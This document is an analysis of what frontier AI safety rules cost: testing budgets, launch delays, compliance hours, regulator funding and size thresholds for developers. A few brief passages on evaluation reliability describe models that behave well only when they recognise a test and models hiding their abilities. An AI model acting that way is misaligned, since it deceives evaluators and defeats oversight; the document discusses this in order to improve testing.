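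|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-6, Alexander's lower guess | $25 billion | 0.1% | 1% |
| Training one model in late 2027 | $1 billion to $3 billion | 0.8% to 2.5% | 8% to 25% |
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | $500 million | 5% | 50% |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.5% | 5% |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, late 2026, per year | $40 billion | 0.06% | 0.6% |

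The last column may overstate the cost, since Alexander's contacts might have meant 1% of training costs whatever those were.

METR's and Apollo's budgets are annual, so it is fairer to compare them with a developer's total annual spending than with the cost of a single training run. On that basis, Alexander's conclusion holds for a company of Anthropic's size, even though his figure for the training run was probably wrong. It would not hold for a developer that spends $1 billion a year. His $25 million figure may also be out of date, because stronger models need longer tests that use more computing power.

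### Whether testing is a separate cost

Rohit Krishnan (2025), in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepts most of Alexander's premises but doubts that anyone can estimate the cost of testing separately from the rest of development. Engineers have to wait for testers, answer their questions and change their plans, so each round of improvements takes longer. Krishnan calls this "coordination friction". At Facebook, for example, about 2,000 of 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in the legal department, but he thinks they slow the business by much more than that.

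Alexander answered that Krishnan was counting the same cost twice, because the 0.1% covered only the money spent on tests and Alexander had already multiplied it by ten to account for this kind of friction. Krishnan replied that he was happy to accept 1 to 2% as the extra cost, but that friction limits how fast a company can work, which a percentage of the budget doesn't capture.

In a hypothetical example, a developer improves its model in ten-day rounds, and a rule adds one day of testing to each. The testers' salaries might add only 1% to its budget, but 36 rounds would take 396 days instead of 360. If the rule required only ten days of tests on the finished model, the developer would lose at most ten days. Krishnan's objection is therefore much stronger against rules that require testing throughout development.

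The American state laws are toward the cheaper end because they don't require a company to stop and test after every round of development. The EU's Code of Practice could disrupt development more because it calls for evaluation throughout a model's life.

Neither writer has measured the friction. Alexander's tenfold increase came from informal conversations, and the Facebook example gives the size of a department but not its effect on the business. Krishnan concedes that Facebook presumably keeps its lawyers because they prevent enough trouble to justify the delay. He regards much AI safety work as ordinary engineering that any good product needs, and a company would do that part without a law.

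### Asking language models to estimate the hours

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and estimate the staff hours they would need. The rules he tested were two California privacy regulations and a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Each had an official estimate to compare with.

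| Rule | Official first-year hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90 to 250 | 400 to 580 |
| California rules on automated decisions | 240 to 360 | 80 to 300 | 450 to 730 |
| Federal reports on advanced models | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concluded that the official estimates were probably too low. The first-year evidence is mixed, because ChatGPT's figures were often below the official ones. For later years, all three models gave higher estimates of the time the California rules would take than the state's economists did.

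He then applied a similar method to New York's law in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). The models estimated that a frontier developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These estimates are for the June 2025 bill, before New York removed its rules on testing, audits and unreasonable risk, so complying with the final law should take less time.

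Even the highest estimate is small for a large developer. At $500 an hour, a generous rate chosen for illustration, 2,810 hours would cost about $1.4 million. Rinehart argues that policymakers shouldn't dismiss compliance costs, but his numbers support Alexander's view that the direct costs are low. These estimates count staff time but leave out computing power and lost sales.

Official estimates are also an unreliable standard. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Officials often relied on an analyst's judgement and had few ways to check it afterwards.

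A language model can cheaply list the tasks in a bill for many imagined companies, and it might find work that an official forgot. But it has no records of how long those tasks took, and several models may agree only because they learned from the same articles. Rinehart takes the wide range of answers as a sign that the law's costs are unpredictable, but it could equally mean that the models are bad at estimating hours.

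A better trial would use a law that companies already follow, so that researchers could compare the models' estimates with the companies' time sheets. Rinehart calls all his estimates "heroic" and treats them as a rough check, which seems about right.

### The price of a 30-day wait

A delay can cost far more than the work that causes it. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a LawAI paper, gives an example from American environmental law, which requires the federal government to study the effects of major projects before approving them. A 2014 official report put the cost of one such study at $250,000 to $2 million. The average study took 1,675 days, more than four and a half years, and any losses from the wait came on top of the study's cost.

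For the large developer in the first section, a 30-day wait would cost $30 million, about the same as Alexander's tests. A wait could now cost the biggest companies much more. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was $81 billion in November 2026, or about $222 million a day.

Take an imagined developer less than half that size, with $36.5 billion in annual revenue, or $100 million a day. Its tests cost $25 million, and a new law makes it wait 30 days before releasing its next model. The sales it loses can be estimated as:

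Lost sales = days the rule adds × extra sales per day from the new model + sales lost to rivals

| Assumption | Calculation | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| The company can sell nothing for 30 days | 30 × $100 million | $3 billion |
| Older models keep selling, and the new one would add 10% | 30 × $10 million | $300 million |
| The same, but 25 of the days overlap with other launch work | 5 × $10 million | $50 million |
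| The new model would add 10%, there is no overlap, and 2% of existing sales go to a rival for a year | $300 million + 2% of $36.5 billion | $1.03 billion |

A rule about new releases leaves the company's existing models on sale, so a delay costs only the extra money the new model would have brought in. In this example that is $10 million a day, so a delay of more than two and a half days costs more than the tests. The $3 billion figure would be right only if an order also took the existing models off the market.

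The 10% is a plausible guess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. That is about 13% growth a month, but some of it would have come from older models. Lost sales also overstate lost profit, because a company has to pay for chips to serve customers. If chips take half the revenue, $300 million in lost sales becomes $150 million in lost profit, still six times the cost of the tests.

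The loss depends most on how many days the rule adds to a launch. If testing overlaps with other launch work, the loss falls from $300 million to $50 million. Rivals' actions matter almost as much. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in that quarter to a period when its models compared less well with its competitors', which suggests that customers switch. A law that makes every developer wait removes much of this risk, although a developer still suffers if a rival has just released a model. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic postponed a training run on its own, so it evidently thought it could afford some delay.

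Alexander's figures also show why delay matters more than spending. He equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If the lead shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of that advantage, losing 2% of computing power would shorten it by three to six days. A 30-day halt in development would shorten it by 30 days, five to ten times as much. Delaying only the public release would shorten the lead by less, since staff could keep working on the next model.

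The three American state laws and the EU's AI Act don't impose a fixed wait, so Alexander's estimate is reasonable for laws like these. It would be badly wrong for a rule that kept finished models off the market for months, as China's review can.

### Whether compliance takes people from safety research

Someone who can design a test for deceptive behaviour could probably also study how to prevent it, and few people can do either. If a law makes that person spend months on reports, the public might end up less safe.

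Rinehart's range of 1,070 to 2,810 hours is about half a year to a year and a half of work for one full-time employee, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours. That is at most 1.4% of the yearly hours of a 100-person safety team, but it could take up 28% of the time of five specialists if they did all the work. In practice lawyers would do much of it, which is a reason to think that a large company's researchers would lose little time.

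Required tests are also often useful research. For example, a team may learn how a model hides its abilities. Developers lose more when a rule prescribes an outdated test and staff have to run it alongside the one they trust. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem by letting developers choose their tests.

There is little direct evidence. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation, but the estimate covers every industry and doesn't measure what employees would otherwise have done. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical employees to safety projects in November 2026 shows that a rich company can enlarge its safety staff when it wants to, but not that the newcomers can replace experienced researchers. Developers could settle much of the argument by publishing a comparison of how their safety staff spent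 their time before and after SB 53 took effect.

Krishnan also worries that brilliant young researchers may not want to join a company full of compliance work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the opposite has happened at Anthropic, where many recruits came because of its responsible practices. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and people attracted by a safety mission might still dislike paperwork. But his experience suggests that testing itself doesn't put off good researchers.

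Testing uses chips that could have done other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research into more capable AI. If the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, they get worse service for a while, but new abilities arrive on the same dates. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have more time, but customers wait longer for those abilities. Gan finds that taking it from customers is better when they have a lot to gain from the finished technology. When they have less to gain, it makes sense to take some from capability research as well.

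In Gan's main case, moving computing power from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting danger is lower. These figures depend on assumptions about how much safety a given amount of computing power produces, which nobody knows. The distinction between computing power for customers and for research is still useful for a testing law, because a company can run large tests without slowing its research if it is willing to serve fewer customers for a few weeks.

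### Waiting until AI can do the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier propose avoiding some of these costs with an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until software can do most of the compliance work at a low price. They say they usually disagree about regulating AI, but both expect AI to do much of this work before long. Under their proposal, supporters of regulation would accept a delay, and opponents would accept that the rule will eventually apply.

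Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and that either make someone without advanced training 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halve the cost of doing so. Human experts now have to check whether a model has either effect, and a large company can afford them more easily than a small one. The law would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated test could do this check. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It would also have to cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every company on fair terms, and summarise its findings for a human reviewer.

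If companies tested 1,000 models and five were dangerous, software with a 1% error rate would flag about ten harmless models along with the five, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false. It would also have about a 5% chance of missing at least one of the dangerous models. People would still have to review the results, and someone would first have to run expensive human trials to measure the error rates.

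O'Keefe and Frazier accept that the rule could also come too late, because a dangerous ability might arrive before the software that can test for it cheaply. In a shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), they add that a Secretary who opposed regulation could put off making the finding. A legislature could fix this by setting a deadline after which the rule applies anyway. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that someone could misuse an accurate test for pathogen-making ability as a guide for training a model to be better at it.

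Much compliance work seems suitable for automation. Software can already run standard question sets, attack a model with thousands of prompts and draft reports, and it could track changes in the law. Marino and Lane argue that companies will need such tools however much money they have, because people can't check AI systems as quickly as developers change them. The tools have to be reliable, though. Marino and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how well language models judge compliance with the AI Act. A developer that uses its own model to test the next one could still miss a flaw that both share.

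Other tasks will take longer to automate. Guards have to protect a data centre in person. Some tests need human attackers or novices working in a laboratory, and better software won't speed those up much. It also won't remove the opportunity cost of the chips that automated tests use.

Automation cannot shorten a fixed waiting period. If software cut the imagined developer's testing bill from $25 million to $2.5 million, a 30-day wait would still cost it $300 million in sales. Lawmakers can reduce that loss through their choice of when the wait starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait of 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, before a developer may use a new version of a model internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would start when the developer gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of that version, and the developer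 could keep training the model in the meantime. Each further version would need its own wait, so the developer would have to choose between using an older version now and a better one later.

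## The shortage of testers, computing power and regulators

A waiting period before release helps only if someone uses it to test the model. The largest developers can easily pay for tests, but evaluators also need time with the model, and few people have the right skills. Governments have the same shortages and much smaller budgets.

### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Axios interviewed people who test frontier models. Some said they used to get weeks to study a new model before its release and now get days. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer caps their use.

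Suppose, with invented numbers, that the connection allows 1,000 task attempts per day and four groups share it equally for five days. Each group gets 1,250 attempts, but a group that wants to try 200 tasks eight times each needs 1,600. More money wouldn't help, because the developer sets the cap.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short testing windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. Evaluators "have to stay on their good side" to see the next model, which gives them a reason not to complain and perhaps to soften their criticism. A legal right of access would probably help them more than a grant would. The funder Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that access would become even harder to get as developers tightened their security.

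Money matters more for building the tests. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy details of such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $1 million to $2 million for 20. The Russian and North Korean governments bid for the same flaws, which pushes up the price.

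Buying the flaws also creates a dilemma. Testers who keep a flaw secret leave the software's users exposed to it, but if they report it, the maker can publish a fix, and later models may learn about the flaw in training.

### The price of repeating a test

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article connected with the EvalEval Coalition, collects prices for testing AI agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard project spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). This covered 21,730 agent runs, each a single attempt at one task, at an average of under $2 per run. Some benchmarks cost far more than others. Running one frontier model through all of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829.

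The price of testing depends heavily on the software around the model, which gives it tools and limits how long it keeps trying. Another project spent $22,000 comparing different set-ups on the same tasks, and the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest. Paying more doesn't reliably get better results. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent solved 40% of the tasks for $1,577, while another, using a different model, solved 42% for $171. Testers who want a model's best performance have to try several set-ups, because they can't be sure in advance which one will produce it.

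Testers have to repeat each test, because an agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. On one customer-service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts.

A company buying an agent cares about the 25% because it needs reliable work. A tester looking for danger repeats the test because an attacker may need only one success. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, running the test eight times raises the chance of seeing it succeed at least once to 34%.

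The bill grows by multiplication:

Cost of a test = price of one full pass × number of set-ups × number of repeats

Testing one model on GAIA with five set-ups, each repeated eight times, would cost $2,829 × 5 × 8, or about $113,000, at the benchmark's highest price per run. Repeating the leaderboard's whole programme eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. These benchmarks measure ordinary skills, and a laboratory trial with novices would add the cost of wages and equipment. Such amounts are small for a large developer but too high for many academic groups.

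Testers can run simple question-and-answer benchmarks with far less computing power. Researchers have cut the amount needed for one by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the best shortcut in the article cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. This shortcut keeps only the tasks that earlier agents have passed 30% to 70% of the time. It is a poor choice for danger tests because it drops the tasks that no earlier agent could do, which are the most likely to reveal a new danger.

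Evaluators could also save money by not repeating each other's tests. A developer, a university and an auditor may each run the same benchmark on the same model because the others published only a final score. The article recommends sharing full test records in a common format. But a full record of a test for dangerous skills might contain a working attack, so testers could share it only with people they trust.

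Skipping an expensive test is risky because dangerous abilities become cheaper to use. Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that testing new abilities thoroughly and on time might cost millions of dollars a year. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. At those rates, an attack that takes $10,000 of computing today would cost about $11 to $1,100 in a year. Evaluators who can't afford to test for that attack now may not learn of it until many more people have the money to carry it out.

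### Why test results are harder to trust

Many frontier models now score so high on routine cyber tests that the results barely distinguish them. If an older model solves 95 of 100 tasks and a new one solves 97, the new model might be slightly better, or it might be capable of much harder attacks that the test doesn't include. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark. A high score could therefore reflect dangerous capabilities or just training on the test questions.

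Easy tests used to be useful because a model that failed them was probably safe. Now that models pass them, testers need tests that "rule in" a risk, to use Open Philanthropy's term. These tests are so demanding that a model that passes could almost certainly do serious harm. Open Philanthropy suggests using tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days. Few people can write such tasks, and writing them is slow.

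A benchmark can also be faulty. In the original version of the customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. To catch mistakes like this, someone has to read what the agent did. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was flawed. Longer tests add to this reading, and more chips don't reduce it.

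Repeating a test doesn't help if the model recognises it. A model that behaves well whenever it notices a test will do so every time, and the evaluators will become more confident in a wrong answer. Chan says evaluators have to work out how a model that knows someone is watching would behave elsewhere. A more realistic test is harder to recognise, but it costs more to build and gives an agent more opportunity to do real damage.

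Some dangers have no accepted test. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint would require evaluations for loss of control and for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, although there is no agreed way to measure either. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop the methods later with the companies whose models it would test.

### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI, the US government's testing body, has very little money for this work. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts the total nearer $15 million by including half of a two-year loan. By October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

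IFP also estimates that each technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year in total. At that price, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP estimates that a basic version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and one that could do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027.

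The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains neither provision and doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the work to the Under Secretary but authorises no money for that office, which would have 180 days to write most of the rules.

The separate bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year, the most that House rules allowed, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Representative Obernolte, who sponsored all three proposals, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million.

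The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, though a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). The head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been acting director since. NIST lost more than 700 jobs between the start of 2025 and early 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026).

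Paul Christiano, one of the centre's best-known researchers, has joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. He remains a senior adviser at CAISI, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will not take part in model evaluations. Khan considers such overlap almost unavoidable, because hardly anyone learns to test frontier models without working for a company that builds them. Rules against conflicts of interest are necessary, but applying them removes experienced testers from evaluations.

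Since June, CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments, so nobody outside government can check them or build on them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think a closer connection to the president might bring more money.

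More money would help, but it wouldn't fill the posts quickly. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. The centre also hires only US citizens, normally for in-person work in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST's careers page. Khan thinks that with $100 million a year, CAISI's main problem would be finding specialists and setting up classified computers, since running tests takes much less computing power than training models. IFP's budget likewise sets aside only about 8% as much for computing as for staff and overheads. The $320,000 leaderboard bill would be small at that scale, but it is about 3% of CAISI's current $10 million.

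The government could also borrow testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. This is probably the fastest way to add capacity, especially for classified cyber tests. But it would add a step to the review and take staff away from other government projects.

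### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. Transformer calculates that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It adds that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. The institute has no power to make companies hand over their models, so it depends on their goodwill, as private evaluators do.

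The EU's AI Office has that power but few people to use it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 staff in the office's evaluation unit, and *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports 38 additional people for monitoring AI companies. The two figures may count many of the same people.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A request takes the office much less work than a test, because the company does most of it. Eight think tanks want the team to grow to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). AI Founders expects enforcement to depend mainly on complaints until then.

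### Six models and two teams

OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. A small example shows how easily that could happen.

Suppose a government tester has two teams, each test occupies one team for four weeks, and the law allows six weeks from the day a developer submits its model. The two teams can do 26 tests a year, and developers submit only 20 models. But companies like to launch at similar times, and one autumn six models arrive on the same day.

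| Models | Test ends | Position when the six weeks run out |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | Week 4 | Fully tested |
| Third and fourth | Week 8 | Half tested |
| Fifth and sixth | Week 12 | Not started |

Four of the six developers could release their models without a finished test, even though the testing teams have spare time over the full year. The rule is weakest when the queue is longest, so a developer that expected a bad result could choose to submit its model then.

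The tester could meet the deadline by cutting each test to two weeks. Each team would then finish three models in time, and official statistics would show that every model was tested on schedule. But each model would get half as much testing, so the tester could miss abilities that appear only after long or repeated attempts.

Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead of letting the model through automatically. Every developer would get a full test, but the third and fourth would wait two weeks beyond the deadline, and the fifth and sixth would wait six. If each day of extra waiting cost a developer $1 million in income, the four would lose $112 million altogether.

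The government could also hire four more teams, so that all six models could get a full test at once. With eight people per team at IFP's figure of $350,000 each, this would cost $11.2 million a year, a tenth of what the developers would lose in that autumn. The six teams would be busy testing only about a quarter of the time, but they could use the rest to build better tests. Developers would be better off paying for this through a fee. But the government would struggle to find 32 more specialists, whom the developers also want to hire.

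### Whether rules on different harms compete

Rules on bias, privacy and child safety also need staff, chips and officials' attention. If the supply of these is fixed, a new duty to test for one harm could leave fewer resources for addressing another.

OpenAI's blueprint concentrates on catastrophes and, Khan notes, leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. She says these are among the harms behind most AI regulation and its continuing costs for companies that sell products. She calls the choice defensible but also convenient for OpenAI. A narrow job is easier for a small agency, and Khan warns that CAISI's proposed tasks already compete for the same scarce experts. But someone who cares mostly about unfair hiring could reasonably fear that concern about future disasters will draw officials away from harm that is happening now.

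Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, reply that most of the work needed to address present harms and catastrophic risks is shared. Their main example is red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. One exercise can reveal offensive answers, dangerous information and how easily someone can manipulate the model. They also argue that a law against present harms gives legislators something to amend when new dangers appear, and that worry about catastrophes can win support for laws that cover discrimination too. They accept that many uses of AI will still need their own rules.

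How much the work overlaps depends on the resource. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bias test takes a team three weeks and a biological weapons test takes five, and that each includes two weeks of arranging access and setting up the software. The tests take eight weeks separately, or six if the team sets up once for both. If the launch is five weeks away, the team still has to cut some of the work.

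The specialists overlap much less. A virologist can't do much for a bias test, and an expert in employment law can't judge a laboratory protocol, so neither kind of testing takes specialists from the other. The tests are more likely to compete for the time of the engineers who run them all, the lawyers who write all the reports and the managers who have to read them. Tokson and colleagues are therefore most convincing about methods and equipment, and less so about staff working to a deadline. They offer arguments rather than measurements, and the best evidence would be developers' time sheets.

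The EU shows both patterns. Missing standards delayed the rules on hiring and credit systems but not the duties on frontier models. But McNeil describes one new Brussels team that will deal with sexually explicit deepfakes as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If thousands of people complain about deepfakes in a month, the team's few dozen officials will have less time for the other risks.

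In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would spread the work more widely by leaving child protection and most rules on use to the states. Federal officials would have less to do, but developers' lawyers would still have to deal with both federal and state regulators.

### Who gets tested first

When there aren't enough testers, someone has to choose which models to test, and each method favours different companies and harms.

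| How testers choose | Served first | Left waiting or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | Companies that finish their paperwork early | Anyone who launches in a busy month |
| Order of arrival, with a deadline that lapses | The same companies | The public, which gets the last models untested |
| Highest fee | The richest developers | Smaller developers, and tests that no company wants to pay for |
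| Company's choice | Developers that volunteer, and the testers they like | Models from developers that refuse |
| Complaints | Harms with victims who know about them | Dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet |
| Estimated danger | The most capable models | Small models, including any that are dangerous despite their size |

Most real systems mix these methods. The American federal review uses a classified threshold for danger, but developers decide whether to take part. The EU's Code of Practice relies partly on evaluators that companies hire, so a large developer can outbid a small one. The small developer can then use an exception for companies that tried and failed to find an evaluator.

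Complaints are a good guide to everyday harms, because rejected borrowers and deepfake victims have a reason to report them, but a bad guide to catastrophic risks, such as a pandemic, that haven't yet harmed anyone. A regulator that handles both should probably reserve some staff to work only on catastrophic risks.

For frontier models, ranking by danger makes the most sense, but testers need a quick way to do it. In the example with six models, suppose the two teams split the models and first spend half a week on each, comparing it with older ones that have already had a full test. This takes a week and a half. If four of the models turn out to be no stronger than the older ones, only two need the full four weeks, and the teams finish after five and a half weeks, just inside the deadline and without hiring anyone. If a third model also needed the full test, they would miss the deadline.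 The method also depends on the quick comparison being right, and quick comparisons usually rely on standard benchmarks that are too easy for strong models.

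## Small developers and academic researchers

Large developers can outbid small ones for scarce testers and can more easily bear every fixed cost. How much a law hurts small developers therefore depends mostly on the threshold above which it applies. The American frontier laws have high thresholds that exempt nearly all start-ups and universities, but China's filing system and the EU's checks on hiring tools apply to developers of any size.

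### A fixed cost of $421,500

The highest chatbot estimate for New York's original bill was 2,810 hours of work in the first year, which comes to $421,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode about compliance costs (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), puts a start-up's average spending at about $55,000 a month, or $660,000 a year. The table compares the $421,500 cost with four budgets.

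| Developer | Yearly spending | $421,500 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up spending $55,000 a month | $660,000 | 64% |
| Well-funded start-up | $10 million | 4.2% |
| Developer at the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold | About $333 million | 0.13% |
| Large developer | $1 billion | 0.04% |

The start-up in the first row would pay none of this, because current frontier laws exempt it. According to O'Keefe and Frazier, training a model with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, about 150 times the start-up's annual spending. The 64% is a possible outcome if legislators remove the thresholds but keep the duties.

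The share also depends on the assumed hours and hourly wage. The lowest chatbot estimate, 1,070 hours, would bring it down to 24%, as would keeping the 2,810 hours but paying $56.40 an hour, the average wage that California's economists used for a privacy rule. Rinehart thinks such wages are too low for small businesses, which often have to hire outsiders, and found a going rate of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants. Frazier similarly argues that a start-up's first employee is rarely a lawyer, so even updating a privacy policy can mean paying an outside firm about $5,000.

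### Compute, revenue and spending

Legislators can measure a developer's size in three main ways, and each protects different companies.

| Threshold | Spares | Main weakness | When a developer knows it is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Anyone who can't afford a huge training run | Training gets cheaper, so smaller firms reach it | Before training |
| Revenue | Young companies with few sales | Misses a rich laboratory that sells nothing | When it adds up the year's sales |
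| Spending on AI | Companies with small budgets, whatever they build | Someone has to decide which spending counts | As the bills come in |

How many developers a rule covers depends on where its threshold is set as much as on what the threshold measures. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 operations, the level at which the EU's lightest duties begin. California combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue test, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

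Lobbying helped set these levels. According to the California State Assembly, legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. New York first defined a large developer by compute, then switched to revenue when it amended its law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

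The FRONTIER Act's tiers add a spending test. Congressman Scott Franklin argues in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that tying coverage to research spending keeps start-ups outside the bill's scope. That is largely right, since few start-ups spend $1 billion on AI. But the bill counts spending on security and evaluation towards the total, so more safety testing could push a developer close to the threshold into a higher tier. Excluding those two items would fix this.

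California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The law, as reproduced by AGORA, directs the department to favour criteria that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can check. Compute best meets the first condition. But the department can only make recommendations, so an outdated threshold stays in force until the legislature changes it.

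### Growing past the threshold

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold gives companies little reason to stay small, because the $421,500 cost of complying is less than 0.1% of $500 million.

SB 53 gives no grace period to a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would give such a company 90 days to publish its first framework, or until a year after the bill's enactment if that is later. A start-up can also cross the threshold by being acquired, because both measures count the revenue of any company that controls it.

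The EU's systemic-risk threshold is harder on growing companies because it has no revenue test. At the 2023 price, reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations would cost about $10 million. If testing the model added $1 million, or a tenth, a developer might reasonably stop training at 9 × 10^24 operations to stay below the threshold.

### Building on someone else's model

Most small AI companies adapt a large company's model or pay to use it. In California and New York, this doesn't make them frontier developers, because only their own computing counts towards the threshold.

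In the EU, someone who modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power originally used to train it usually has only to document the changes. But if the model has systemic risk, they must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For a model trained with just over 10^25 operations, a third of that computing power would cost about $3.3 million at the 2023 price. A start-up with rich investors could afford this, but the $55,000-a-month start-up could not.

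A start-up may also sell many slightly different versions of one model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that such versions often behave alike, though not always, and that applying the same requirements to each may be impractical. It suggests regulating developers or families of models instead. A small company with 20 versions could then run one full set of tests and a few spot checks instead of 20 full sets.

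Exempt companies could still pay indirectly if their suppliers passed on costs, though the amount would usually be small. The hypothetical developer with $36.5 billion in revenue could recover a $25 million testing bill by raising prices about 0.07%. A start-up that pays it $10,000 a month would then pay about $7 more each month.

Losing access to models would hurt small developers much more. If a rule delays a model, or leads its developer to stop publishing weights, the start-ups that planned to build on it have to change their products. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off two models because of export controls, and every business that relied on them lost access at once. Thresholds don't protect against this, so a law that applies to only five companies can still disrupt thousands of others.

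### Cheaper training and dangerous small models

As chips improve, a fixed compute threshold gradually applies to smaller companies. If the price of computing halved every two years, a rate chosen for illustration, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost $25 million in 2027 and about $3 million in 2033. Because of SB 53's revenue test, a small company that could then afford such a run would face only the law's lightest duties.

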